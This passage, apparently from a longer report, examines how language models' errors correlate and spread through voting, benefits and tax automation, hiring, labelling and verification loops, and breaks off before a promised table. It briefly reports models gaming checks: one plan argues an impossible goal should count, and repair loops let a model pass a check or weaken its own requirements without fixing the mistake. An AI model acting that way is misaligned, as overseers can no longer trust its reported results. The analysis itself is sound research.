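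This is consistent with the radar experiment. In both studies, voting did better than the average program but not the best one, and it fell well short of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. The radar result looks more impressive because the average included one program with more than ten thousand failures, which any two sound programs could outvote.

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member even when the members' errors are independent. If three such readers have error rates of 1%, 10% and 20%, the majority is wrong 2.3% of the time. That is much lower than the readers' average error rate but more than twice the best reader's. A vote that fails to beat the best model is therefore weak evidence of shared errors on its own. The effectiveness figure is stronger evidence because it accounts for the programs' separate failure rates.

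Chen found the same problem with models of unequal accuracy. Across all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard benchmark, and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix. Chen also compared three models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best model. The mixed group was more accurate in all 60 random divisions of the data, by an average of 2.7 points. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2.0 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

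A program could send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. On Chen's easier mix, choosing perfectly for each question would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%, but four methods for choosing a model achieved almost none of that gain. One of them, a language model given a summary of every model's strengths, sent every question to the best single model.

On the contest problems, the stronger models' mistakes were less similar to other models' mistakes than the weaker models' were, which complicates the claim that better models make more similar mistakes. However, the contest study compared which tests two faulty programs failed within one problem, while Kim and colleagues compared which wrong answer two models chose. Weaker models also shared simple faults that stronger ones avoided. In one problem, 254 programs used a method too slow for large inputs. Four models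 wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none.

### Why do the models fail together?

Eckhardt and Lee showed that hard inputs are enough to make independently written programs fail together. Several models could also learn the same misconception from shared training data, or misread an ambiguous specification in the same way. If the answer key is wrong, answers marked as failures may be correct.

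A useful first step is to compare the wrong answers. If a mathematics problem is too hard, 67 models should give a variety of wrong answers, but if they all give the same one, they probably share a misconception or the answer key is wrong. Chen reports whether each answer was right, but not whether the wrong answers matched, so any of these explanations could apply to the 17 MATH-500 problems.

Answer keys need checking before anyone concludes that more accurate models make more similar errors. Suppose 2% of the keys are wrong and good models give the true answer to those questions. For models that score 90%, a fifth of their apparent errors come from the key, and the models share those errors. For models that score 60%, the share is at most a twentieth. Wrong keys would therefore make accurate models look more alike, which is the pattern Kim and Goel and their colleagues found. An expert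 could settle this by solving the questions again, starting with those where the best models agree on an answer that differs from the key.

Ambiguous specifications can't explain all shared failures, because failures also cluster on contest problems with precise specifications. The radar study attributes most of the errors it found to weaknesses in the specification, but the main error looks more like a mistake in geometry, since it is clear what it means for three points to fit inside a circle. An ambiguity did affect programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, because two ways of comparing angles were equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different results under the specification's rounding rule. To separate the effects of ambiguity from the models' own mistakes, researchers could clarify the specification, generate the programs again and count how many shared failures disappear.

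Shared training data is the hardest explanation to test. Every pair of models in the leaderboard studies answered the same questions, but pairs with the same developer or architecture agreed more, which suggests that something about the models matters too. The contest study argues that memorised solutions weren't the main cause, because most of them would be correct and memorisation would make the strongest models fail most alike. That is reasonable for copied solutions, but models could still learn the same bad method from the same texts. Students in the 1986 study also tended to make mistakes in geometric calculations, and they had no web-sized training set, so the difficulty of these calculations probably explains part of the radar result.

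A cleaner experiment would train small models of the same design, some on the same data and others on separate data, and test them all on the same questions. If the models trained on the same data shared more errors, the data would be the cause. Any errors shared by models trained on separate data would have to come from the design, the questions or the answer key.

### What this means for planning facts

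These studies used exam questions, mathematics problems and code. None tested models on listing facts for a planner, so their percentages don't apply to the hospital's notices.

The code experiments are the closest match to the carrying rule, because a model writes the rule from a description much as it writes a program from a specification. If the description doesn't mention the cooler, several models may all omit `(cooler-on)`, much as separate coding systems produced the same wrong circle. A vote among the models would then keep the faulty rule.

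Reading a door notice is usually easier than solving a contest problem, so different models should fail on the same notice less often than on the same problem, except when the notice has a phrase such as "works complete, awaiting inspection". This is a prediction based on how the tasks differ, not a measurement.

The hospital could measure how often models fail on the same notices by giving several models the 100 notices whose doors the staff have already checked. If two models each misread five notices and their errors were independent, they would share three or more errors less than once in a thousand such tests. Three shared errors would therefore be strong evidence that the models don't fail independently, and the staff could read those notices to look for a common phrase.

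Finding no notice that every model misread would be much less conclusive, because the true rate of such notices could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, if errors on different doors were independent, a day with ten closed doors would have a 26% chance of putting at least one false line in the file, even if the hospital required every model to agree. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the hospital would need to test about 3,000 notices without finding one that every model misread.

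## How do errors spread through automated decisions made at scale?

The hospital robot makes one delivery at a time, but a benefits office may process hundreds of applications with the same software in a day. One fault can then affect hundreds of people before anyone looks at a result.

In another invented example, a language model reads each applicant's monthly income from a payslip, and a program grants a benefit to anyone who earns less than $2,000. If the model reads an income as $150 too high, an applicant who earns $1,900 is refused the benefit, while one who earns $1,200 still gets it. Suppose the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100. The program then refuses 31% of applicants who earn $1,950 but only about 0.1% of those who earn $1,700. The rate of wrong decisions therefore depends on both how accurately the model reads payslips and how many applicants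 earn close to the limit.

A rule about a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the applicant has a child, has no such margin. Misreading the fact changes the decision whenever the rule's other conditions don't already settle it.

Errors affect rankings differently from fixed limits. If the office can afford only 50 grants and gives them to the lowest earners, one misreading can change two decisions, because another applicant takes the place of the one who drops out. Reading every income as $150 too high would make the office refuse everyone within $150 below a fixed limit, but it wouldn't change the ranking. An optimiser that divides a budget to relieve as much hardship as possible will favour applicants whose hardship the model overstates, for the same reason that the robot's planner picks doors falsely listed as open.

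### Fifteen wrong refusals or three hundred

Suppose 300 eligible people apply, and each has a 5% chance that the model misreads a document badly enough for the office to refuse them. The office wrongly refuses 15 people on average. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is

√(300 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.8,

so most batches have between 8 and 22 wrong refusals.

Now suppose the errors share a cause. In one batch out of twenty, a new payslip layout makes the model read yearly income as monthly income, and the office refuses all 300 people. In the other batches, the model makes no mistakes. The average is still 15 wrongful refusals per batch, but the standard deviation is 300 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 65.

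The variance formula from the repeated-run test also covers the cases in between if n is the number of applicants and r is the correlation between any two applicants' errors.

| Correlation between applicants' errors | Average wrong refusals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 21 |
| 1 | 15 | 65 |

A correlation of 0.01 is almost impossible to notice in a few files, but it doubles the standard deviation for a batch of 300.

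A steady number of errors can also have a shared cause. If the model always misreads payslips from one employer, and 15 of the 300 applicants in every batch work there, the office wrongly refuses those 15 each time. If any of them apply again next month, the office refuses them again.

### Audits, appeals and liability

If all errors come from faults that affect whole batches, and 5% of batches are faulty, an auditor who checks all 300 files in one batch has a 95% chance of finding no errors. If errors were independent, 300 clean files would be good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but here they only show that one batch is clean. Checking one file from each of 60 batches would reveal a fault 95% of the time, with a fifth as many files to check.

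Checking one file per batch before the letters go out is enough to catch a batch-wide fault, because every file in a bad batch is wrong. When errors are independent, the same check finds a mistake only 5% of the time and corrects only that mistake.

If everyone who was wrongly refused appeals and the office only reruns the model, fewer than one of the 15 independent errors would recur on average. The misleading payslip layout, however, would probably cause all 300 refusals again. An appeals team that can handle 25 cases per batch would also fall far behind with 300 appeals. But 300 similar complaints would make a common cause much easier to spot than 15 unrelated ones would.

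Whether errors are independent or shared also matters to whoever pays for them. If the software's supplier owes $1,000 for each wrong refusal, the expected bill is $15,000 per batch either way. A reserve of $25,000 would almost always cover independent errors, but shared errors cost $300,000 in one batch out of twenty. Selling to more offices doesn't spread this risk if the same fault affects all of them at once.

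### What do errors and refusals cost?

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* estimates the monetary cost of errors in a system that combines a language model with a rule engine (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025). The model translates a tax case into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a Prolog engine calculates the tax. The system gives no answer if the program fails or runs for more than ten seconds. A stricter version also requires two attempts to give the same amount.

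If y is the true tax and ŷ the calculated tax, the cost of a case is

- ŷ − y, if the system overstates the tax
- 0.2(y − ŷ), if it understates the tax by more than $5,000 and more than 10%
- $270, if it refuses, which is what the average American spends on filing
- nothing otherwise.

A supplier who pays for the system's errors must charge at least the average cost to break even. The formula also has a threshold. On a tax bill of $40,000, the cost jumps from nothing to about $1,000 when the understatement rises from $4,999 to $5,001.

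The researchers tested the system on 100 invented cases under simplified US tax law. In the versions of the system below, people had already translated the law into Prolog, and the model saw five similar cases with correct translations. The last two columns split the published average cost per case, attributing $2.70 of it to each refusal among the 100 cases.

| Model | Rule for answering | Right | Wrong | Refused | Cost of refusals | Cost of errors |
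|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | One attempt | 86 | 9 | 5 | $13.50 | $2.28 |
| | Two attempts agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $27.00 | $2.28 |
| | Prolog and direct calculation agree | 71 | 5 | 24 | $64.80 | $0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | One attempt | 87 | 8 | 5 | $13.50 | $234.49 |
| | Two attempts agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $37.80 | $2.28 |
| | Prolog and direct calculation agree | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143.10 | $0 |

For GPT-5, a second attempt removed three wrong answers but didn't reduce the cost of errors. The three were probably small understatements, which add no cost under the formula, while the expensive mistakes happened both times. GPT-4.1 was left with the same $2.28 error cost, so the two models may have made the same mistake. Comparing the result with the model's own calculation from the text removed nearly all of this cost, but led to many more refusals.

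GPT-5 was cheapest with a single attempt, at $15.78 per case. (The paper's text gives that price for the two-attempt rule, but its results table lists it for one attempt.) GPT-4.1 gained far more from a second attempt, which removed a few very large errors.

Repeated mistakes were more common when models calculated the tax without Prolog. Two attempts by OpenAI's o3 produced the same wrong amount in 17 of the 100 cases. Independent arithmetic errors would hardly ever produce the same wrong amount twice.

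### One wrong line in a tax form

A wrong rule can affect far more people than a misread document. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models turn US tax forms into a program with a separate function for each calculated line. The system ran the program on returns with known answers and had the model rewrite any function that gave a wrong result. The researchers then tested the finished program on returns written by accountants.

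For the 2024 tax year, GPT-5.5's program got 91.4% of lines right but only 35.3% of returns. The main cause was an error on line 35a of Form 1040, which calculates the refund. The error made every return with a refund wrong and did not affect the others.

A correct rule helps as many people as a wrong one would harm. For 2025, GPT-6 got 66% of returns right when it calculated each one separately with access to web search, and 100% when it wrote a program. However, the returns used to repair the program tested only 44% of its branches, so a wrong rule for an unusual taxpayer could go undetected. Han and colleagues also compared 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with reference versions. Six of the functions were wrong. In a seventh case the error was in the reference version, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

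Sometimes the error starts in the input documents. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) inserted contradictions into tax cases, such as a statement that a couple filed jointly in a case that also said they filed separately. Although the prompt allowed the model to leave the answer blank, the four most accurate of the six models returned the tax for the original case 63% to 76% of the time. A program receiving that number would have no sign of the contradiction. When the researchers instead removed a necessary figure, these four models almost never returned the original answer.

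The same four models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions when prompted only to check whether the facts were complete and consistent. Refusing the flagged cases lowered accuracy on sound ones by at most about five percentage points. The models could therefore detect most of the contradictions, but usually didn't act on them while calculating.

### Labels that bias later estimates

Offices and researchers also use language models to label documents and then calculate statistics from the labels. Labeling errors bias these statistics when the errors are related to what the researcher is comparing.

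Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two towns, and 20% of the letters from each town mention a disability. In the north town, where people type their letters, the model finds all of these letters. In the south town, where people write by hand, it finds only half. Its labels are 95% accurate overall, but they show a false gap of 10 percentage points between the towns. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 13 points, and more letters would only narrow it around the wrong value. If the model had mislabelled a random 5% of letters in both towns, the estimated gap would be close to zero.

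Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, correct this bias with a random sample that experts label by hand. They call the method design-based supervised learning. In its simplest form, each document gets a corrected value

Ỹ = Q + (R/π)(Y − Q),

where Q is the model's label, Y is the expert's label, π is the probability of choosing the document for checking, and R is 1 if the expert checked it and 0 otherwise. The full method replaces Q with a prediction based on the model's label and other information about the document.

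In the south town, the model labels 100 letters as mentioning a disability. If experts check a random 100 of the 1,000 letters, each letter's chance of being checked, π, is 0.1, and the experts find about ten mentions that the model missed. Each of these adds 1/0.1 = 10 to the total, bringing it to about 200, the true number. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 4 for the experts' labels alone, so the model's labels still make the estimate more precise.

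The correction doesn't identify the other 90 or so letters the model missed, so it can't repair decisions about individual applicants. It also requires every letter to have a known, nonzero chance of being checked by experts. If experts check only the letters the model marks as doubtful, they will never find errors in the letters it classifies with high confidence.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues with 90% accurate labels, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. On a real set of 500 texts, an older model's labels were 78% accurate, and the share of misinformation estimated from them was off by 9 percentage points. A correction using 100 expert labels removed nearly all the bias, and the intervals contained the true value 96% of the time.

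The people who check a model's labels may also make mistakes. To correct for this, Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, have ordinary coders label a random sample and an expert review a random part of it. The expert's labels correct the coders' labels, which then correct the model's. When the coders' labels contained useful information, this method reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels.

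### When labels change a study's conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a model's labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. They used 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos in the UK take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they checked whether the difference between two groups of texts was statistically significant.

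The larger models, which date from 2025 or earlier, gave the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. This figure averages their rate of false findings and their rate of missed or reversed findings. Random conclusions would have an error rate of 62.5% by the same measure.

Statistical significance is also a threshold, and the error rate approached 70% for results close to it. Some of these errors would occur with any labels, because changing a few labels can move a borderline result across the threshold. Prompt wording had very little effect on the average risk. But a researcher free to choose among the models and prompts could get a false finding for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for both deliberate and accidental cases.

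Statistical corrections, including design-based supervised learning, reduced false findings to the intended rate. But they raised the rate of missed findings by as much as 60 percentage points, so a study that uses them may need many more expert labels to detect a small difference.

### When many firms use similar models

Different organisations can also make the same errors. Kim and colleagues, who measured agreement on wrong answers in the leaderboard data, also simulated hiring with 60 résumés and 20 language models. Each simulated firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms filling the same kind of job, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If every firm had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. The 20 firms excluded about as many people as five or six firms choosing at random would have.

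Some applicants may have been unsuited to the job. Twenty perfect recruiters who each interviewed a quarter of applicants would all choose the same quarter and exclude the other 75% without making a mistake. The exclusion rate measures agreement between firms. To measure the harm from shared errors, a researcher would need to know how many excluded applicants were good candidates.

In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out the theory of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They showed that firms can make worse hires overall when they all adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each firm used before.

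Suppose two firms want to hire the same outstanding candidate. Each firm recognises her 75% of the time using its own method, independently of the other. With a shared tool, they would each recognise her 90% of the time but always get the same answer. If both make an offer, she picks one at random. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Other firm uses its own method | Other firm uses the shared tool |
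|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own method | 46.9% | 41.3% |
| Firm uses the shared tool | 56.3% | 45.0% |

Each firm gains by switching to the shared tool, whatever the other firm does. But when both switch, each firm's chance falls from 46.9% to 45.0%, and the chance that neither recognises her rises from about 6% to 10%.

Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who also worked on the hiring simulation, replied that applicants may gain on average. The number of jobs is fixed, so about as many people find work with a shared tool as without one. When firms agree on whom they want, those people get several offers and can choose the one they like best. In the example, the candidate gets two offers 90% of the time with the shared tool and 56% of the time without it.

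A second simulation by Kim and colleagues, with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each had one job, supported this prediction. Applicants who found jobs did best, on average, when all firms used the same model. Firms that used language models did worst when they all used the same one and best when they used the latest models, whose greater accuracy apparently outweighed their more similar errors. Applying widely also helped applicants less when firms shared a model. Sending 30 applications instead of one then made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

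The average excludes people who found no job, so it doesn't capture the loss to someone whom the shared model always ranks too low. The argument also depends on a fixed number of places, so that when a firm wrongly rejects one applicant, another gets the job. No other applicant gains when an office wrongly refuses a benefit that every eligible person should receive.

### Forecasts with similar errors

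People who consult several models before a decision may get less independent advice than they expect. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlations between the three models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

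At the average correlation of 0.77, combining the three forecasts reduces the variance of their errors by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were uncorrelated.

The correlation is weaker evidence that the models share biases, because the same outcome is part of every model's error. Suppose half the answers are yes, and two forecasters who know nothing about the questions pick numbers independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors would still have a correlation of

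0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86.

Calculating the correlation separately for the yes and no questions would remove this effect. The average errors are more direct evidence of a shared tendency, since all three models overestimated the chance of yes by 7 to 14 percentage points.

Spiro then looked for signs that these errors had spread to human forecasters. For 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, he compared the site's combined human forecast from before that month with the first one after 1 February 2023. The human forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20), but both people and models tend to move towards the truth as evidence comes in. After he controlled for this, a 10-point gap between the models' forecast and the human one predicted a shift of only 0.2 points towards the models, which was not statistically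 significant.

The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't rule one out. It also used models that didn't exist in early 2023, so the forecasters couldn't have consulted them. The Metaculus crowd was considerably more accurate than any of the three models, so its forecasters had little reason to follow them. Spiro recommends a randomised experiment in which only some forecasters can use a model, ideally with less experienced people among the participants.

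## Which checks stop an error, and which repeat it?

A check compares a language model's output with another source, and it can catch a mistake only if that source doesn't contain the same mistake. The validator that approved the robot's route through door 4 worked correctly, but it checked the route against the file containing the false line.

The table orders the checks by what they compare the output with, from the grammar of PDDL to the hospital itself. It applies each check to the false line `(open door-4)` and the carrying rule without `(cooler-on)`.

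| Check | Compares the output with | False line about door 4 | Missing cooler condition | What it may share with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | PDDL's grammar | Passes | Passes | Nothing, but it has no information about doors or medicine |
| Planner or validator | The supplied files | Passes | Passes | The false line or the faulty rule itself |
| Second reader | The notices and instructions | Caught, if the second reader understands the notice | Caught, if the instructions mention cooling or the reader knows about it | Confusing wording, training data, missing information |
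| Simulator | A programmed copy of the hospital | Caught, if the door states come from elsewhere | Caught, if the simulator tracks temperature | The door list, or its programmer's assumptions |
| Sensors and execution | The hospital | Caught on arrival, or earlier by a door sensor | Caught by a thermometer | The decision about what to measure |

The parser is the only check here that can't share a mistake with the language model, but it is also the least informative. In *TEXT2WORLD*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models write action rules for 101 domains. The descriptions named each action but deliberately left out its preconditions and effects, so the models had to infer them, as the hospital's model had to infer the need for cooling. With two worked examples and up to three corrections, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24 correct domains, 12 that still had syntax errors, and 65 that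 parsed but were counted as wrong. The parser therefore stopped 12 of the 77 faulty domains, although a few of the other 65 may have differed from the reference only in form.

### A model proposes and a verifier rejects

A validator is much more useful when the action rules are right and the language model supplies only the plan. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) presents a general design based on this division of work.

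In LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes a plan and programs called critics test it. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each action's preconditions hold or whether a trip stays within its budget. For PDDL plans, the hard critic can be the validator VAL. Soft critics assess style and preferences, and may be language models themselves. If the critics find faults, a controller combines their feedback into a new prompt, and the language model proposes another plan. The prompt may list every fault, mention one, or just ask for another attempt. The system returns a plan only when all the hard critics accept it.

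The hard critics must be sound, meaning they never accept a plan that breaks the rules they check. Bad proposals then can't produce a bad plan, but they can leave the system with no plan. In early tests with VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, and 70% of logistics problems. It solved only about 10% of problems in a disguised version of Blocksworld, which replaces the names of the actions with unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast". The language model rarely proposed a workable plan there, but every plan the system returned had passed VAL.

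Language models have since become much better planners. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, GLM-5 solved 82% of 600 disguised Blocksworld problems on its own, though GPT-5.2 solved only 6%. A verifier is still needed, because GLM-5 gave no correct plan for the other 108 problems, and a validator with the right rules would reject every wrong plan offered for them.

A model's arguments for its plan also have no effect on a verifier. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave OpenAI's o1-preview 100 block problems with impossible goals. It identified 27 as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. In one case, its output included the argument that a goal condition should count because it had been true at some point during the plan. VAL would reject that plan because it checks the goal conditions against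 the final state. However, an LLM-Modulo system can't establish that a goal is impossible. It runs out of attempts, whereas a complete planner can search every possibility and report that no plan exists.

Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient than the loop when the problem suits it. They intend the loop for problems that planning languages express poorly, such as travel requests that mix firm limits with loose preferences. On one travel benchmark, adding critics raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate about sixfold from the 0.7% reached by the best prompting methods.

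### Who checks the verifier's rules?

LLM-Modulo's guarantee has the same limit as the planner's because a plan that passes VAL is only "guaranteed correct by its model", in the paper's words. With the faulty carrying rule, VAL would accept a plan that leaves the cooler off.

The loop might, by chance, do slightly better than a planner here. A planner leaves out any step that the rules don't require, whereas a language model might propose switching the cooler on because medicines often need cooling, and VAL would allow the extra step. But the hospital couldn't rely on this, because nothing in the system requires the step.

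Kambhampati and colleagues have people contribute before planning starts, because reading every proposed plan would take too much time. A domain expert works with a language model to write the action rules, then corrects and approves them once per domain. End users help complete the description of each problem.

Having a pharmacist review the carrying rule is a good check because noticing once that the rule doesn't mention the cooler would improve every later delivery. But an omission is hard to notice, and if the pharmacist misses it, the mistake will be repeated each time the rule is used. Asking the pharmacist what must be true before the robot may move a refrigerated medicine would probably work better than asking whether the rule looks right, because the pharmacist would answer without relying on the model's draft.

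Review works less well for the doors because their states change daily. A single review can't cover those changes, and comparing the whole list with the notices every morning is nearly as much work as writing the list by hand.

Language models can also help write the critics. In the travel study, a model listed the kinds of critic the task needed, with light human supervision, and implemented several of them. This saves work but allows another common-mode failure, because a model that leaves cooling out of the carrying rule may also leave it off the list of things to check.

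### Can another language model spot the mistake?

A second reader goes back to the notice or the instructions, so it doesn't have to rely on the file. Its value depends on how often it repeats the first reader's mistakes. With the earlier mix of easy and confusing notices, a second reader of the same notices would miss 34% of the first reader's errors, while one that worked from photographs would miss about 2%.

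Language models did poorly as checkers in early experiments. Kambhampati and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT-4 tried to colour the points of a graph so that no two linked points had the same colour. It was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. When it reviewed its own answers, the results got worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

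Hu and colleagues tested how well a language model finds errors in action rules, the closest match to the hospital's carrying rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the domains, and the model and human annotators checked them separately. The checking model's accuracy was 55.0%, and its agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.10, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

The published precision (56.2%) and recall (45.0%) imply that half the domains were faulty, so guessing would have achieved 50%. For every 20 faulty and 20 sound domains, the model flagged 9 faulty ones and 7 sound ones, so it would have accepted the other 24, of which 11 were faulty. If half of all newly generated domains were faulty, 46% of those the model approved would be faulty too, so asking for new domains until it approved one would hardly help.

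These percentages would fit a sample of only 40 domains, and the model is now old. A newer experiment suggests that language models have become much better at finding this kind of error. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) tested models on 12 standard domains in which earlier researchers had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. The models had to identify the wrong lines from the names of the actions and facts.

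The score for this task is F1, which combines precision (the share of proposed changes that were right) with recall (the share of necessary changes that the model proposed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

The best model from 2025 scored 0.53. The best from 2026, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87 at its higher reasoning setting. It found 83% of the necessary changes, and 93% of the changes it proposed were correct.

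That is a large improvement, but GLM 5.2 may not find 83% of the errors in the hospital's rules. The prompt stated that the domain was flawed, so the experiment didn't measure false alarms on sound domains. The domains are also public, so the models may have memorized the correct versions. And the errors were random changes, which differ from a language model's own mistakes. Another model could easily notice that `(cooler-on)` had been randomly deleted from a rule, particularly if the domain still had an action for switching the cooler on. The omission would be harder to notice if it came from the instructions.

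Even newer critics can have trouble with a model's own errors, as the one in Rosa and colleagues' pipeline did.

### Judges that share the mistakes they judge

Kim and colleagues measured what happens when the judge and the judged model share errors. They took the most accurate model from each company on the Helm leaderboard and used its answers as the answer key for the other models. If both models gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it as correct. If the other model was right and the judge was wrong, the judge marked the right answer as an error. The difference between the judged and the true accuracy is therefore

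P(both give the same wrong answer) − P(the other model is right and the judge is wrong).

Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60. Both are wrong on 15 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 9 of them. The judge credits the weaker model with 64 correct answers instead of 60, because it accepts those 9 wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones. If their errors were independent and each wrong option were equally likely to be chosen, the judge would credit it with only about 51.

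Kim and colleagues found that each judge tended to overrate weaker models, sometimes by a wide margin when the model came from the judge's own company. The judges underrated stronger models because they couldn't reward a right answer to a question they had got wrong. A developer who picks a reader for the hospital with such a judge could therefore choose one that repeats the judge's mistakes over one that corrects them. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and model against known correct answers.

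The judges in this experiment only compared answers. A judge that has to explain its decision, or look up the relevant sentence in a notice, may do better. But a judge is hard to test when nobody can write a reliable verifier for the task. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) points out that this makes it easier to mistake a language model for a competent critic.

### Two trucks on a collision course

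A simulator can catch mistakes that are not obvious from the grammar or the source text. But as Kambhampati and colleagues note, somebody has to write the simulator, and its contents matter as much as a validator's. The hospital's simulator will let the robot through door 4 if it takes its door states from the language model's list, but will stop the robot if it takes them from door sensors. It will detect the spoiled medicine only if somebody has programmed it to track temperature, much as the kitchen program had to track contamination.

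*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a physical model with a second check. In the paper's example, two trucks must drive to their destinations at the same time, arrive within 20 seconds and stay at least a metre apart. A robotic arm then unloads them. The language model writes a plan and, separately, a list of formal requirements. A program compares the two, and a control tool then searches for movements that satisfy both and are possible under the machines' physical models.

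The first plan had the arm unloading while the trucks were still driving. The model itself had required that the arm start on truck 1 only after the truck arrived, so the program found the contradiction without simulating any movement. The program works out which events the plan forces into a particular order, then marks each requirement as true, false or unknown. It rejects only the false ones, so it never reports a contradiction that isn't there, but it leaves questions of distance and speed to the control tool.

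The corrected plan failed for a physical reason. Both trucks drove in a straight line at a metre per second and reached the point where their paths crossed at the same moment. When the tool reported this, the language model sent truck 2 on a detour of 37 metres, which made it miss the deadline. In the third version, each truck drove 20 metres along the sides of a square, and the two stayed about 7 metres apart.

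The trucks still moved at the same time in the final plan, so this repair kept every requirement. But it left no room for delay. A truck that averaged 0.99 metres per second would arrive late, even though the plan passed.

Checking the plan against the requirements can miss an error because the same language model writes both, a weakness the truck example doesn't show. If the model leaves the deadline out of both, they agree and the check misses the omission. The model can also change its requirements in response to an objection, so it could satisfy the tool by weakening them. The hospital would have the same problem if its language model wrote both the carrying rule and a safety requirement for medicines, and omitted cooling from both.

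Dai and colleagues looked for such cases by comparing the accepted results with the original English missions, using scripts and manual inspection. With GPT-5, the control tool found a solution in 128 of 140 runs (91.4%), and 123 runs (87.9%) satisfied the mission. The other five accepted runs were silent errors, a fairly low rate. But four of the five came from ten runs of two difficult household missions in the same scene. The errors seem to be tied to particular inputs, so running those missions again would be a poor safeguard.

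### Sensors, thermometers and silent alarms

Door sensors would reveal the false line before the robot left the pharmacy, instead of when it reached door 4. But a sensor can only measure what it was built for. If a door awaiting inspection were open, a sensor would correctly register it as open, even though nobody is supposed to use it.

Even careful monitoring can fail to catch the missing cooler condition. Some robots check an action's preconditions before carrying it out, as in the household experiments with vision-language models, but they get the list of preconditions from the action model. If `(cooler-on)` isn't in the rule, the robot won't check the cooler, so the monitor repeats the omission.

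A thermometer in the medicine compartment avoids this problem because it measures the actual temperature. It should sound an alarm whenever a refrigerated medicine gets too warm, using a limit from the pharmacy's records. If the language model decides which deliveries need the alarm, it can repeat the mistake it made in the carrying rule.

A check that has stopped working can look the same as one that finds no errors. Suppose the hospital compares the list with ten door sensors every morning, all ten doors are closed, and the model's errors are independent at 5% per door. The comparison should find at least one error on 40% of mornings. If it were working, ten mornings in a row without an error would happen only 0.6% of the time, so the staff should suspect that it has stopped running. They could test it by adding a false line to the list and removing it before the planner starts.

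### What a repair loop repairs

When a check rejects an output, many systems send the reasons back to the language model and ask it to try again. This fixes many outputs, but it also makes a pass weaker evidence that the output is correct, because the model may have found a change that passes the check without correcting the mistake.

The first example is parser feedback. Hu and colleagues returned syntax errors to the model up to three times, then compared the preconditions with the reference. Their averages appear to count unreadable files as zero, so F1 for preconditions can be estimated separately for files that were readable at first and files that needed correction. The last two columns give these estimates.

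| Model | Readable at first | Readable after correction | F1, readable at first | F1, corrected files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | 89.1% | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.5% | 72.3% | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5% | 64.4% | 0.82 | 0.35 |

The corrected files were much less accurate. This is probably partly because difficult domains cause both syntax errors and wrong preconditions, so the correction may not have made the files worse. But the parser would have rejected these files before they were corrected, and afterwards it could read them even though many of their preconditions were still wrong.

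Planner feedback has a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues used a loop that stops when the planner solves the file or the attempts run out. The prompt includes an instruction to preserve the meaning of the task, but the loop doesn't check whether the model has done so. The researchers compared each base model with a version trained on similar problems, then added the loop to the trained version. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of readable files that the planner solved, and the second is the average overlap between the file's facts and the reference.

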